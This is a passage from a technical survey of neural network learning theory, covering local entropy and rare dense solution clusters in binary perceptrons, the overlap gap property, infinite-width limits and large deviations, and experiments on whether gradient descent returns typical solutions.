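However, good generalisation does not require high local entropy. The teacher makes no errors, yet it is isolated, and its surroundings look exactly like those of a typical solution. In *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020) studied a linear classifier on overlapping Gaussian clouds and found a different geometry. In that model, the local entropy increases as the weights approach a classifier with the lowest achievable error, so the best solution lies inside a wide flat region.

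For networks with continuous weights, researchers usually speak of flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the training loss. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with first proposing in 1997 that flat minima tend to generalise well. It also interprets flatness as a form of margin. If the boundary between two classes lies far from the training data, moving it slightly does not change how any training point is classified.

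Flatness is harder to define in deep networks than local entropy is in the binary perceptron. A common type of hidden neuron outputs its weighted input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply its incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but many measures of flatness change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) lists this objection along with experiments in which sharp minima generalised well or flatness was negatively correlated with generalisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle. It favours the interpretation that the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, pushes training towards regions of high local entropy.

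In an early experiment that went beyond artificial data, Baldassi and colleagues trained multilayer networks with binary weights on images of handwritten digits. The smallest network that could fit every training image misclassified about 2.4% of test images, and one with roughly ten million weights misclassified 1.25%. When they walked at random from a trained solution to other solutions, the test error rose and the density of solutions fell. This agrees with the perceptron theory, but a random walk from one starting point does not show what a typical solution of such a network looks like.

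### Adding more weights than the data require

Modern networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. With enough weights, the isolated solutions might disappear or at least become a minority. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a random-feature model in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*.

In this model, a teacher perceptron labels inputs that each have D entries. The student receives N features instead of these entries. Each feature is the sign of a random weighted sum of the entries, and the student learns one binary weight per feature. Increasing N therefore adds weights without changing the task or the P training examples.

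The replica calculation gives two separate transitions. At P/D = 2, the interpolation transition, where solutions first appear, occurs when α = P/N falls to about 1.045. The local-entropy transition, where large dense regions of solutions first appear, occurs when α falls to about 0.906. For P = 10,000 examples with D = 5,000 entries each, these thresholds correspond to about N = 9,570 and N = 11,040 weights.

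Between the two transitions, solutions exist but are isolated or belong to small, disconnected clusters. In simulations at P/D = 3, with inputs of 201 entries, none of the four algorithms tested found a solution before the local-entropy transition. After it, efficient algorithms find solutions, but isolated solutions that generalise poorly remain exponentially more numerous, however many weights we add.

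The same simulations compared simulated annealing, which is meant to sample from the flat measure, with three other algorithms on the same task. In small networks with many spare weights, simulated annealing found solutions whose errors matched the theory for typical solutions, but it stopped finding solutions when the researchers enlarged the network at fixed ratios. The others, including a version of stochastic gradient descent adapted to binary weights, reached clearly lower errors. The simulations therefore measured a difference between typical and trained solutions, at least at sizes where both can be found.

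The 2022 study located the local-entropy transition by examining solutions with the largest possible margin. If even their local entropy dips as the distance grows, they no longer belong to one extended dense region. This criterion is simpler than the original weighted count but stricter, so it probably places the transition at a slightly lower α.

A larger margin did not always improve generalisation. Near the interpolation transition, averaging all solutions with at least a given margin produced the lowest error when that minimum margin was zero. The best minimum margin became positive only with enough additional weights.

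They also trained networks with continuous weights. One had nine hidden neurons and learned 10,005 examples with 2,001 entries each. When the network had fewer than about 3,600 weights, stochastic gradient descent and a message-passing algorithm both failed on most datasets. At that threshold, gradient descent still reached clearly different solutions from different starting points. In a convex model, where the loss landscape has a single valley, the solutions would shrink towards one point as fitting became impossible. The differences suggest that solutions still exist below 3,600 weights, where both algorithms usually fail.

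Deeper networks trained on images of digits and objects behaved similarly, and their solutions became flatter as the networks grew. These experiments show that the trained solutions are flat, but they cannot show that those solutions are rare because they did not sample or calculate typical solutions for the same networks.

### The overlap gap property

The overlap gap property precisely links how solutions are arranged to how hard they are to find. In its simplest form, it means that any two solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. For example, there might be no pair of solutions that differ in 10% to 20% of their weights. Stronger versions exclude certain distances within groups of several solutions.

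The overlap gap property prevents stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the training data change slightly, from succeeding. Suppose a stable algorithm solves one dataset of the symmetric perceptron, and we replace that dataset in many small steps with an independent one, running the algorithm after each step. Its output starts at the first solution and ends up differing from it in about 50% of the weights. Since no step changes the output much, it must at some point differ from the first solution in about 15% of the weights. If the overlap gap also holds between solutions to the datasets along this path, no two solutions can differ by that amount, so the algorithm must fail on at least one dataset. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes that a large class of algorithms is stable in this sense.

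Typical solutions can be isolated even when a problem has no overlap gap, because rare solutions can be exceptions to the isolation, while a single pair of solutions at a forbidden distance is enough to violate the gap. This explains how a problem can have isolated typical solutions and still be easy to solve.

A problem with an overlap gap can still have an efficient algorithm. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, cites shortest-path problems as an example. Researchers already knew of efficient algorithms for certain systems of equations in binary variables with overlap gaps, but had regarded these systems as exceptions because of their simple algebra. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) still describes the overlap gap's role in general algorithmic hardness as undetermined.

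### What mathematicians have proved

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that rare connected clusters exist in both the original and the symmetric model. At low constraint density, one cluster contains solutions that differ in almost all their weights but are connected by a path of single-weight changes within the cluster. An efficient algorithm finds solutions in this cluster with high probability. In the symmetric model, clusters spanning a fixed fraction of the weights exist even close to capacity. The corresponding result for the original model requires additional assumptions.

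The cluster in the symmetric model contains an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. Gong and Li's theorem implies that such clusters are also rare in the original perceptron, because every solution in them has a close neighbour.

A long connected cluster need not be dense in the sense of the 2015 calculation, where nearly every weight vector around the centre is a solution. In *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019) began to test whether such dense regions exist. A dense region must contain groups of any number of solutions, all at the same small distance from one another. For small enough α, they showed that exponentially many pairs exist at any distance proportional to N, though one step of the argument relies on numerical optimisation. For groups of three or four, they could prove only an upper bound on the α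 at which such groups exist, and for larger groups they used the replica method.

Other proofs show that typical solutions are hard to reach. *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) shows that neither stable algorithms nor bounded-depth Boolean circuits (networks of logical operations) can sample approximately from the flat measure at any constraint density. Informally, a slight change in the data usually rules out an isolated solution, and the nearest replacement is far away. A stable algorithm can't reach it because its output changes only slightly when the data does.

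This result still allows an algorithm to find isolated solutions without sampling them in the right proportions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) rules that out for stable algorithms. So at low density, a stable algorithm that reliably solves the symmetric perceptron must return atypical solutions at least some of the time. For other algorithms, the evidence that they favour atypical solutions comes mainly from simulations.

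### Where does the problem become hard?

The constraint density at which solutions disappear is better understood than the density at which algorithms stop finding them.

| Model | Event as α increases | Value of α | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron, storage | best algorithms stop succeeding | 0.75–0.77 | simulations |
| | dense regions break up | 0.77–0.78 | replicas and random duality |
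| | solutions disappear | 0.833 | proof |
| Binary perceptron, teacher-student | dense regions break up | 1.1 | replicas |
| | only the teacher remains | 1.25 | replicas |
| Symmetric perceptron, κ = 1 | dense regions break up | 1.58 | replicas |
| | solutions disappear | 1.816 | proof |
| Random-feature model, P/D = 2 | dense regions break up | 0.906 | replicas |
| | solutions disappear | 1.045 | replicas |

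Stojnic's 2025 calculation uses random duality theory, which replaces a hard random problem with a series of simpler ones. Each "lifting level" adds parameters to refine the result. The calculation uses a worst-case definition of local entropy, in which the reference can be any weight vector, not only a solution. At a distance of 0.5% of the weights, the highest local entropy fell from 0.0049 at α = 0.77 to 0.0015 at α = 0.78, compared with a ceiling of about 0.031. At slightly smaller distances and α = 0.78, Stojnic found no reference with exponentially many solutions around it.

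This closely matches the replica result, although the 2015 curves show a dip at 0.78 but no gap until 0.79. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Stojnic found that the two sets of equations become identical in a certain limit. The calculation also stops at the second lifting level, and Stojnic expects small corrections from higher levels.

*Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) calculated a critical density directly and obtained the capacity, 0.833, at the second level of the calculation. Higher levels gave lower values, reaching 0.7764 at the fifth, where successive estimates differed by only about 0.001. Stojnic interprets 0.7764, which cannot be the capacity, as the limit for efficient algorithms. The value is close to the point where dense regions break up, and a similar pattern appears in another model, where algorithms do approach the corresponding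 threshold. This evidence does not prove that algorithms fail above 0.7764.

Another possibility is that better algorithms will work at higher densities. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) calls the gap between existing and findable solutions "apparent" for this reason. According to the 2019 study of the symmetric model, nobody had directly observed the predicted broken-up dense regions in a large binary perceptron, probably because they are so hard to find. The central question is whether efficient algorithms fail exactly where the rare connected structures disappear, and Gong and Li list it as open.

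The symmetric perceptron is a sharper test when α is small. At α = 0.01, solutions exist for κ as small as 10^−30. Barbier and colleagues report that David Gamarnik and co-workers proved an overlap gap, for sufficiently small α, whenever κ is below a constant times √(α/log(1/α)). That expression is about 0.05 at α = 0.01, so solutions exist but stable algorithms fail across many orders of magnitude in κ. An algorithm by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer provably succeeds when κ is above a constant times √α, at least when the input entries are +1 or −1.

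Barbier and colleagues calculated where the local entropy around the strictest solutions changes shape. For κ above 1.239√(α/log(1/α)), there are solutions at every distance from the reference solution. Above 1.429√(α/log(1/α)), the local entropy rises steadily with distance, which is the proposed sign of an easy problem. Both thresholds scale with α in the same way as the proved overlap gap, which supports the theory. But the algorithm is proved to work only for κ larger than these thresholds by a factor that grows as √log(1/α). Either efficient algorithms exist in the range between, or local entropy does not show where the problem becomes hard.

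### Choosing which rare solutions to look for

The standard replica calculation did not reveal the dense regions. In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues checked whether one-step replica symmetry breaking would. They saw no sign of the regions, even when they allowed the parameter m to take values outside its usual range of 0 to 1. The regions appeared only when the researchers fixed the distance between a reference solution and its neighbours.

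Barbier and colleagues later used the standard equations to find clusters with exponentially many solutions in the symmetric perceptron. These clusters correspond to values of m far above 1, and some lie on a part of the curve that physicists had regarded as unphysical. The equations had been available since 2019, but researchers had no reason to examine such values until local entropy calculations revealed the missing clusters.

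The same approach works for other properties. If g(W) is a numerical property of a solution, we can replace the weight 𝒩(W, d)^y with exp(yNg(W)) and calculate how many solutions have each value of g. The replica method can do this calculation if g depends on a manageable set of order parameters. One such property is the solution's overlap with a hidden direction in the data, for which Chen and El Alaoui derived a large deviation principle.

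Zecchina and Perrupato describe an application to a recurrent network, in which neurons repeatedly update one another through random connections. The network's typical fixed points, states that the updates leave unchanged, are isolated and unstable, but a local-entropy calculation revealed rare, dense clusters of stable fixed points. When the strength of each neuron's influence on itself is between about 0.1 and 0.8, the network's own dynamics are chaotic and do not reach these clusters, but specially designed algorithms can find them.

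Each of these calculations describes only the kind of rare solution that its weighting selects. In the teacher-student perceptron, weighting by local entropy finds solutions that generalise better than typical ones, but no value of y selects the teacher, because it has the same surroundings as a typical solution. To select it, we would have to weight solutions by their overlap with the teacher. A theorist can do this in a calculation, having specified how the teacher generates the labels, but a learning algorithm is given only the labels.

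## What do infinite-width theories say about one trained network?

Infinite-width theories describe training by gradient descent instead of counting solutions. Theorists work out how a network trains from random weights as the width n (the number of neurons) of every hidden layer tends to infinity. "Typical" then refers to the distribution over training runs, which is the distribution real networks come from. How much two runs can differ in this limit depends on how the network's output scales with its width.

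### Lazy and rich training

Consider a network with one hidden layer. Neuron i has a vector of incoming weights w_i and an outgoing weight c_i, and it contributes c_i σ(w_i·x) to the output on an input x. The activation function σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The initial weights are independent, with mean zero, and each contribution is of order one. To keep the output finite as n grows, we can multiply the sum of the contributions by either 1/√n or 1/n:

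lazy scaling: f(x) = (1/√n) Σ c_i σ(w_i·x)

rich scaling: f(x) = (1/n) Σ c_i σ(w_i·x)

Under the lazy scaling, the neurons' contributions start with random signs and partly cancel, so the initial output is of order one and approximately Gaussian. During training, the contributions can all change in the same direction. If each changes by about 1/√n, or 1% at n = 10,000, the changes add up to about √n. The scaling divides this sum by √n, so the output changes by an order-one amount. Simon and colleagues explain that the weights and hidden activations barely move in this limit, even though the network fits its data.

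A first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀ therefore approximates the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ lists all the weights, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to them. The course of training then depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output on x. As n grows, the kernel approaches a fixed function that is the same for every seed. With squared error and very small steps, the output follows a linear equation,

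df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, x_j)(f(x_j) − y_j),

where the sum runs over the training inputs x_j and their labels y_j.

With one training example, the solution is f(x) = f₀(x) + r(y₁ − f₀(x₁)), where f₀ is the initial function and r = K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁). At x₁, r is 1 and the initial output cancels, so every run fits the label. Elsewhere, part of the initial random function remains. Suppose r = 0.5 and y₁ = 1, and the initial outputs at x and x₁ are standard Gaussians with correlation 0.5. The trained output at x then has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.87, so about 28% of seeds give a negative output, and widening the network does not reduce that share.

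With more training examples, the trained function is still a fixed prediction plus a Gaussian random function that is zero at the training inputs. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore still differ at infinite width, and the probability of an error at a particular new input may not approach zero as width grows.

The rich scaling behaves differently. The initial output is only about 1/√n, and each neuron has to change by an order-one amount before the output does. Hidden neurons therefore adapt to the data, which researchers call feature learning. The output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how their weights are distributed. If μ is this distribution, then

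f(x) = ∫ c σ(w·x) dμ(c, w).

This is the mean-field description. Hirsch and Willhalm (2024), in *Large deviations of one-hidden-layer neural networks*, set out the training steps for squared error. When a fresh example (x, y) arrives, neuron i changes by

Δc_i = (1/n)(y − f(x)) σ(w_i·x) and Δw_i = (1/n)(y − f(x)) c_i σ′(w_i·x) x,

where σ′ is the derivative of σ. One unit of training time contains n such steps. As n grows, the randomness of individual examples averages out, and each neuron follows a smooth path that depends on the data distribution and the current distribution of all the neurons. The equation for this path is a McKean–Vlasov equation. Each neuron's path is still random because its starting point is random, but the distribution of neurons evolves deterministically. In the limit, every seed gives the same trained function.

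The maximal update parameterisation extends the rich limit to deeper networks by specifying how the initial weights and learning rates depend on width. In both limits, the theory is simpler for a network with infinitely many neurons than for one with 500.

A network of fixed width can either train lazily or learn features. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a teacher with three. When the researchers multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its neurons moved a long way and lined up with the teacher's. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, although the loss still fell. There is also recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, meaning further training on a narrower task, is close to the lazy regime. However, lazy theories often overestimate how much data a network needs because they leave out feature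 learning.

### What the limit theorems guarantee

The limit theorems hold under specific conditions on the inputs, the length of training and the initial weights. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, 2026) proves that untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, converge to a Gaussian limit as the number of channels, the counterpart of width, tends to infinity. The initial weights are Gaussian, and the numbers of layers and inputs stay fixed.

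The mean-field theorem covers training, but only up to a fixed time T. Hirsch and Willhalm's version requires a bounded, smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and initial weights from a bounded region, which excludes Gaussian ones. They add that nobody has shown in general that gradient descent on the distribution of neurons converges to a solution, although it does with certain modifications, such as adding an entropy term to the loss. The theorem can therefore show that nearly all wide networks follow the same path, but not that the path ends at a good network.

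A theorem about typical outputs on a list of inputs fixed in advance can also be correct without describing the worst input, even in a typical network. Take a linear function of n input entries, with random weights of size about 1/√n. An input with random entries of +1 or −1 typically gives an output of about 1. The input whose signs match those of the weights gives about 0.8√n, or 25 at n = 1,000. Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, used the replica method to study such extremes in untrained networks with hidden layers. They fixed the random weights and varied the input, with the number of input entries growing in proportion to the width. The most extreme outputs were usually about √n times the typical output. Their calculation suggests that the extreme inputs form several separate groups with a sine activation function, while a single region dominates with ReLU.

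The limits are only approximate at finite width. *Quantitative CLTs in deep neural networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation for untrained networks of any fixed depth. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) calculates that the kernels of an untrained network of width n fluctuate with variance of order 1/n. Their standard deviation is therefore of order 1/√n, or about 3% at n = 1,000 if the constant is one.

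### Do real networks agree across widths?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested the rich limit on practical tasks. They trained image networks and transformers, the architecture behind large language models, at a range of widths in the maximal update parameterisation. In most experiments, the networks saw little or no repeated data. They had no infinite-width network to compare against, so they used the widest network they had trained.

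| Task | Width at which behaviour was close to the limit | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | 128 | one pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet, photographs | about 512 | four passes, with heavily altered copies |
| Wikitext-103, text | about 4,000 | one pass |

These widths are within the practical range, since the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Besides having similar average losses, wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test inputs and had similar distributions of hidden activations, even where training had made those distributions clearly non-Gaussian. Networks in the NTK parameterisation were less consistent.

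On the harder tasks, narrow networks gradually departed from wide ones during training, so the width needed for agreement increased with training time. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. One is the variance between seeds, which fell in proportion to 1/n, as expected if the limit is deterministic. Averaging the outputs of many networks can remove it. The other is a bias that all narrow networks share, which averaging doesn't remove. In the narrower networks, the bias was much larger than the variance, so the typical narrow network differs from the typical wide one. A single wide network also outperformed an average of many narrow ones.

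When training reused a set of 200,000 images many times, the training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, but the bias and variance on test images tended to zero.

The experiments provide good evidence about typical runs, but they can't measure rare ones. One comparison of hidden activations used eight networks, and eight runs will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs in one run in 10,000. The output comparison used the root-mean-square difference over the test set, which can also hide large differences on rare inputs. If two networks agree everywhere except on one input in 10,000, where they differ by 10, the root-mean-square difference is only 0.1.

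### Why convergence does not control the tails

The mean-field theorem is a law of large numbers. It guarantees that the probability of a given departure from the limit tends to zero as the width n grows, but gives no rate. For example, if the probability of a faulty network were 1/log n, it would tend to zero but still be 11% at n = 10,000 and 7% at n = 1,000,000.

A central limit theorem is more precise, but only about ordinary fluctuations, which are about 1/√n in size for an average of n terms. If the average has standard deviation 1/√n and n = 10,000, a deviation of 0.1 is ten standard deviations, and the Gaussian probability of exceeding it is about 10^−23. The theorem guarantees that the difference between the true and Gaussian probabilities tends to zero, but their ratio could be enormous. Even if the approximation were accurate to within 0.01, the true probability could be 0.005.

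Independence allows a much stronger statement. Let S be the mean of n independent contributions, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. For any positive λ, the average of exp(λnS) is (cosh λ)^n. A positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so

P(S > 0.1) ≤ exp(−0.1λn)(cosh λ)^n ≤ exp(n(λ²/2 − 0.1λ)).

The second step uses the inequality cosh λ ≤ exp(λ²/2). The choice λ = 0.1 makes the right-hand side smallest and gives the Chernoff bound

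P(S > 0.1) ≤ exp(−0.005n).

This bound is about 0.007 at n = 1,000 and 2 × 10^−22 at n = 10,000. The exact probability at n = 1,000 is about 0.0007, so the bound is loose by a factor of ten, but its exponent is nearly exact and the bound holds at every n.

The neurons of a one-hidden-layer network are independent before training, so similar bounds apply to averages over them. Training couples the neurons because every neuron's update in the equations above contains the same error, y − f(x), which depends on all the neurons. Each new example also moves every neuron at once.

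A small shared influence can greatly change the tail. Suppose an unlucky early batch of data in one run in 1,000 raises the chance that each contribution is +1 from 50% to 60%. In those runs, S is close to 0.2. The probability that S exceeds 0.1 is then about 0.001 at n = 10,000, instead of 2 × 10^−22, and widening the network further will not reduce it. Typical runs are unchanged. Coupling need not have this effect, because the shared influences may themselves average out, but showing that they do requires a separate proof.

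### Exponential rates for wide networks

A large deviation principle gives the missing rate. Roughly, the probability that a random network of width n behaves like h is exp(−nI(h)), where the rate function I is zero for typical behaviour and positive for everything else. For averages of independent terms, Cramér's theorem gives the rate as the largest value of λa − log M(λ) over all λ, where a is the average and M(λ) is the mean of exp(λX) for a single term X. In the ±1 example with a = 0.1, the rate is 0.00501.

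Unlike the Chernoff bound, a large deviation principle applies only in the limit. It allows corrections to the exponent that grow more slowly than n. For example, exp(−0.005n + √n) has the same exponential rate as exp(−0.005n), but it is below 1 only when n exceeds 40,000.

Mathematicians have proved such principles for three ways of obtaining the weights.

| Source of the weights | Networks covered | Outside these theorems |
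|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | deep fully connected networks, including ReLU; convolutional networks | networks with attention |
| Bayesian posterior | deep fully connected and convolutional networks with a fixed number of examples | data that grow with the width |
| Stochastic gradient descent | one hidden layer, bounded activation, fresh data, fixed training time | deeper networks, ReLU, repeated data, training to convergence |

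At initialisation, the neurons in each layer are independent Gaussians given the activations in the previous layer, so mathematicians can derive the rate one layer at a time. *Large and moderate deviations for Gaussian neural networks* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi, 2026) proves a large deviation principle for deep networks, mainly with bounded activation functions. *Large deviations of Gaussian neural networks with ReLU activation* (Vogel, 2024) uses Cramér's theorem to extend the result to activation functions that grow at most linearly, for any finite set of inputs. If the activation function grows faster than that, the average M(λ) becomes infinite and the probabilities no longer fall exponentially with width. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) fills a gap in Vogel's argument and covers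 all inputs in a bounded region at once. Its theorem keeps the number of input entries fixed, so it does not apply to Winer and Hanin's extremes.

Rare outputs can be far more likely than the Gaussian limit suggests. Under the lazy scaling with ReLU, standard Gaussian weights and an input of length one, f(x)/√n is an average of n independent products, each a Gaussian number times the positive part of another. The Gaussian limit has variance 1/2, so the probability that this average exceeds a would decay exponentially in n at rate a². Each product actually has the moment generating function M(λ) = 1/2 + 1/(2√(1 − λ²)), and Cramér's theorem then gives a lower rate, 0.18 instead of 0.25 at a = 0.5. With 100 neurons, this event is an output above 5, about seven standard deviations from zero, and it is several hundred times as likely as the Gaussian calculation implies. Extreme outputs are easier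 to reach because the hidden activations can be unusually large too.

Bassetti and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of noisy examples, the Bayesian posterior has the same rate function as the untrained network. Conditioning on the examples changes probabilities only by factors that do not grow exponentially with width. For instance, a factor of 1,000 changes the exponent per neuron by only 0.007 at width 1,000. They interpret the unchanged rate function as another form of laziness.

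Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, gave the data more influence by multiplying the loss by n. They also divided the output by a further √n, which for one hidden layer turns the lazy scaling into the rich one. The posterior rate is then the initial rate plus the loss, up to a constant. It comes from a joint minimisation over the output and the kernel of hidden activations, which is the average over neurons of the product of their activations on two inputs:

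I_post(h) = min over κ of [loss(h) + ½‖h‖²_κ + I(κ)] + constant.

The middle term measures how improbable the output h is given a kernel κ, and I(κ) measures how improbable the kernel itself is. Unless all the labels are zero, the best kernel differs from the one at initialisation, so the features adapt to the data. *LDP for the covariance process in fully connected Gaussian neural networks* (Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch, 2026) also proves large-deviation principles for the posterior in both the infinite-width and mean-field regimes.

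Papagiannouli and colleagues checked the theory on networks with one hidden layer. They drew ten million untrained networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256, and the measured tail rates moved closer to the prediction as the width grew. With this many samples, they could only measure probabilities above about 10^−7, which at width 256 corresponds to rates below 0.063, so the theory remains untested for rarer events.

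They also sampled the posterior at width 128 after conditioning on six points of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. With the loss multiplied by n, the outputs at a new input concentrated around 1.94, close to the predicted value, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Under the usual scaling, the standard deviation was 1.98. The step function equals 1 at that input, so nearly all the networks sampled with the multiplied loss overestimated it by similar amounts.

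Hirsch and Willhalm proved a large deviation principle for stochastic gradient descent on one-hidden-layer networks, under the conditions described earlier. It covers the whole path of the distribution of neurons up to time T. A rare path can arise from unusual initial weights, an unusual stream of training examples, or both. A relative entropy measures how far each of these departs from the distribution it was drawn from. The rate function is the smallest sum of the two relative entropies that can produce the path.

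For example, suppose 1% of the examples in the data source are mislabeled. The probability that about 2% of k examples are mislabeled is roughly exp(−0.0039k), or 10^−17 for 10,000 examples. If training on such a stream reliably produces a certain kind of bad network, then networks of that kind are at least about that likely. They could be more likely, because a different and more probable departure from the typical data might also produce them.

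This also explains how exponential rates can hold despite the coupling between neurons. Each example affects every neuron, but the number of fresh examples grows in proportion to the width, so their shared influence averages out. If the dataset stays the same size as the network grows, an unlucky dataset does not become rarer.

To calculate a probability from the theorem, one would have to find the least improbable combination of unusual weights and data that leads to the behaviour in question. Hirsch and Willhalm note that this optimisation problem has no closed-form solution, and they leave it to others to develop approximations. They describe an extension to several hidden layers as "very far-fetched", and Vogel also considers the problem tractable only for one hidden layer. Macci and colleagues call large deviations of training dynamics a largely open problem.

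## Does gradient descent return typical solutions in deep networks?

In most direct tests, gradient descent finds solutions that generalise better than typical ones. The difference is large when training examples are scarce and usually smaller when they are plentiful. Replica calculations describe solutions drawn at random from the flat measure, so their results would apply directly to trained networks if training amounted to picking a solution at random. Counting arguments about misalignment, which infer what training will produce from how many solutions of each kind exist, also need some version of this assumption. Infinite-width theories instead describe typical training runs.

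### The volume hypothesis

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed that gradient descent contributes little to generalisation. According to their volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well fill a much larger part of weight space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any reasonable method of fitting the data would find one that generalises well, and the architecture would matter far more than the learning rule.

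Minima can differ enormously in volume because networks have so many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that a minimum twice as flat along every weight has 2^N times the volume, where N is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, the factor is about 10^301.

Redundancy also makes some functions far more common than others. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with programs written as strings of bits, where the computer ignores everything after an end marker. Suppose every string has 100 bits. If a function's program takes 10 bits, including the marker, at least one string in 1,024 computes that function, because the other 90 bits can be anything. If a function's program needs all 100 bits, only one string may compute it. Picking strings uniformly at random therefore strongly favours functions with short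 programs.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish stronger and weaker versions of the hypothesis. In the strongest, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of initial weights as the prior. They think this version is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent converges exponentially faster in steep directions than in flat ones. A weaker version requires only that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region be proportional to the region's volume, regardless of where in the region it ends.

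### Comparing probabilities one function at a time

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea directly for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants. They defined a network's function as the list of labels it gives to a fixed test set. For each function, they compared the probability that training from random weights ends at that function with its Bayesian probability, which is the probability that a random network computes the function, given that the network fits the training data.

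To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class problem and counted how often each function appeared. They normally stopped training after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They estimated the Bayesian probability from the Gaussian limit of wide networks.

The Bayesian probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly returned functions from the tiny fraction with high Bayesian probability. The agreement held for several architectures and for data including images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like Bayesian sampling, and that the choice of optimiser and batch size causes smaller differences.

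These differences could still matter for rare networks. A factor of 100 is hardly visible on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it can turn a fault that occurs in one run in 10,000 into one that occurs in one run in 100. A million runs also provide little information about faults rarer than about three in a million. And two networks count as the same function if they agree on the test set, even if they differ on other inputs.

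Peleg and Hein (2024) also object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the Gaussian approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation with a procedure called guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. If the weights are drawn uniformly, the resulting network is an exact sample from the flat measure. But a classifier that guesses at random would label 32 two-class examples correctly only about once in four billion attempts, so these experiments use at most a few dozen examples.

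Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein traced this result to the initial weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights give large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network fits the data. The gradients are then tiny too, so training effectively stops early.

Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 solutions each from SGD and from guess and check, using the small convolutional network LeNet and 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network changes the size of its outputs but not the labels it predicts.

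They also started SGD from solutions that guess and check had found. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the final networks resembled those from ordinary training. SGD therefore did not get stuck at typical solutions in this experiment, and the better solutions it found accounted for only a small share of the flat measure.

Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of three kinds of network to separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD. They attributed effects that appeared with both methods to the architecture, and effects that appeared only with SGD to training. For each setting, they collected 100 solutions per method and repeated the experiment on four sets of training images.

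Widening the networks improved SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged. The probability that random weights fit the data also stayed the same. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either stayed the same or got worse. Peleg and Hein attributed this effect to the architecture. Deep networks can still generalise well with enough data, so they do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

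Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess and check can fail in a simpler model when the model is very wide. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries, by writing it as a product of weight matrices. When the inner dimension of this product, which is the model's width, is very large, random weights produce a matrix whose entries behave like independent Gaussians. Matching the measurements then gives no information about the rest of the matrix, so guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. For two layers without an activation function, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights succeeds under suitable conditions.

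Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind. If the target also has rank one, guess and check fails to reconstruct it with a probability inversely proportional to the depth. The contrast with Peleg and Hein's results suggests that depth helps random solutions when the architecture's bias suits the task.

### What happens with more training data?

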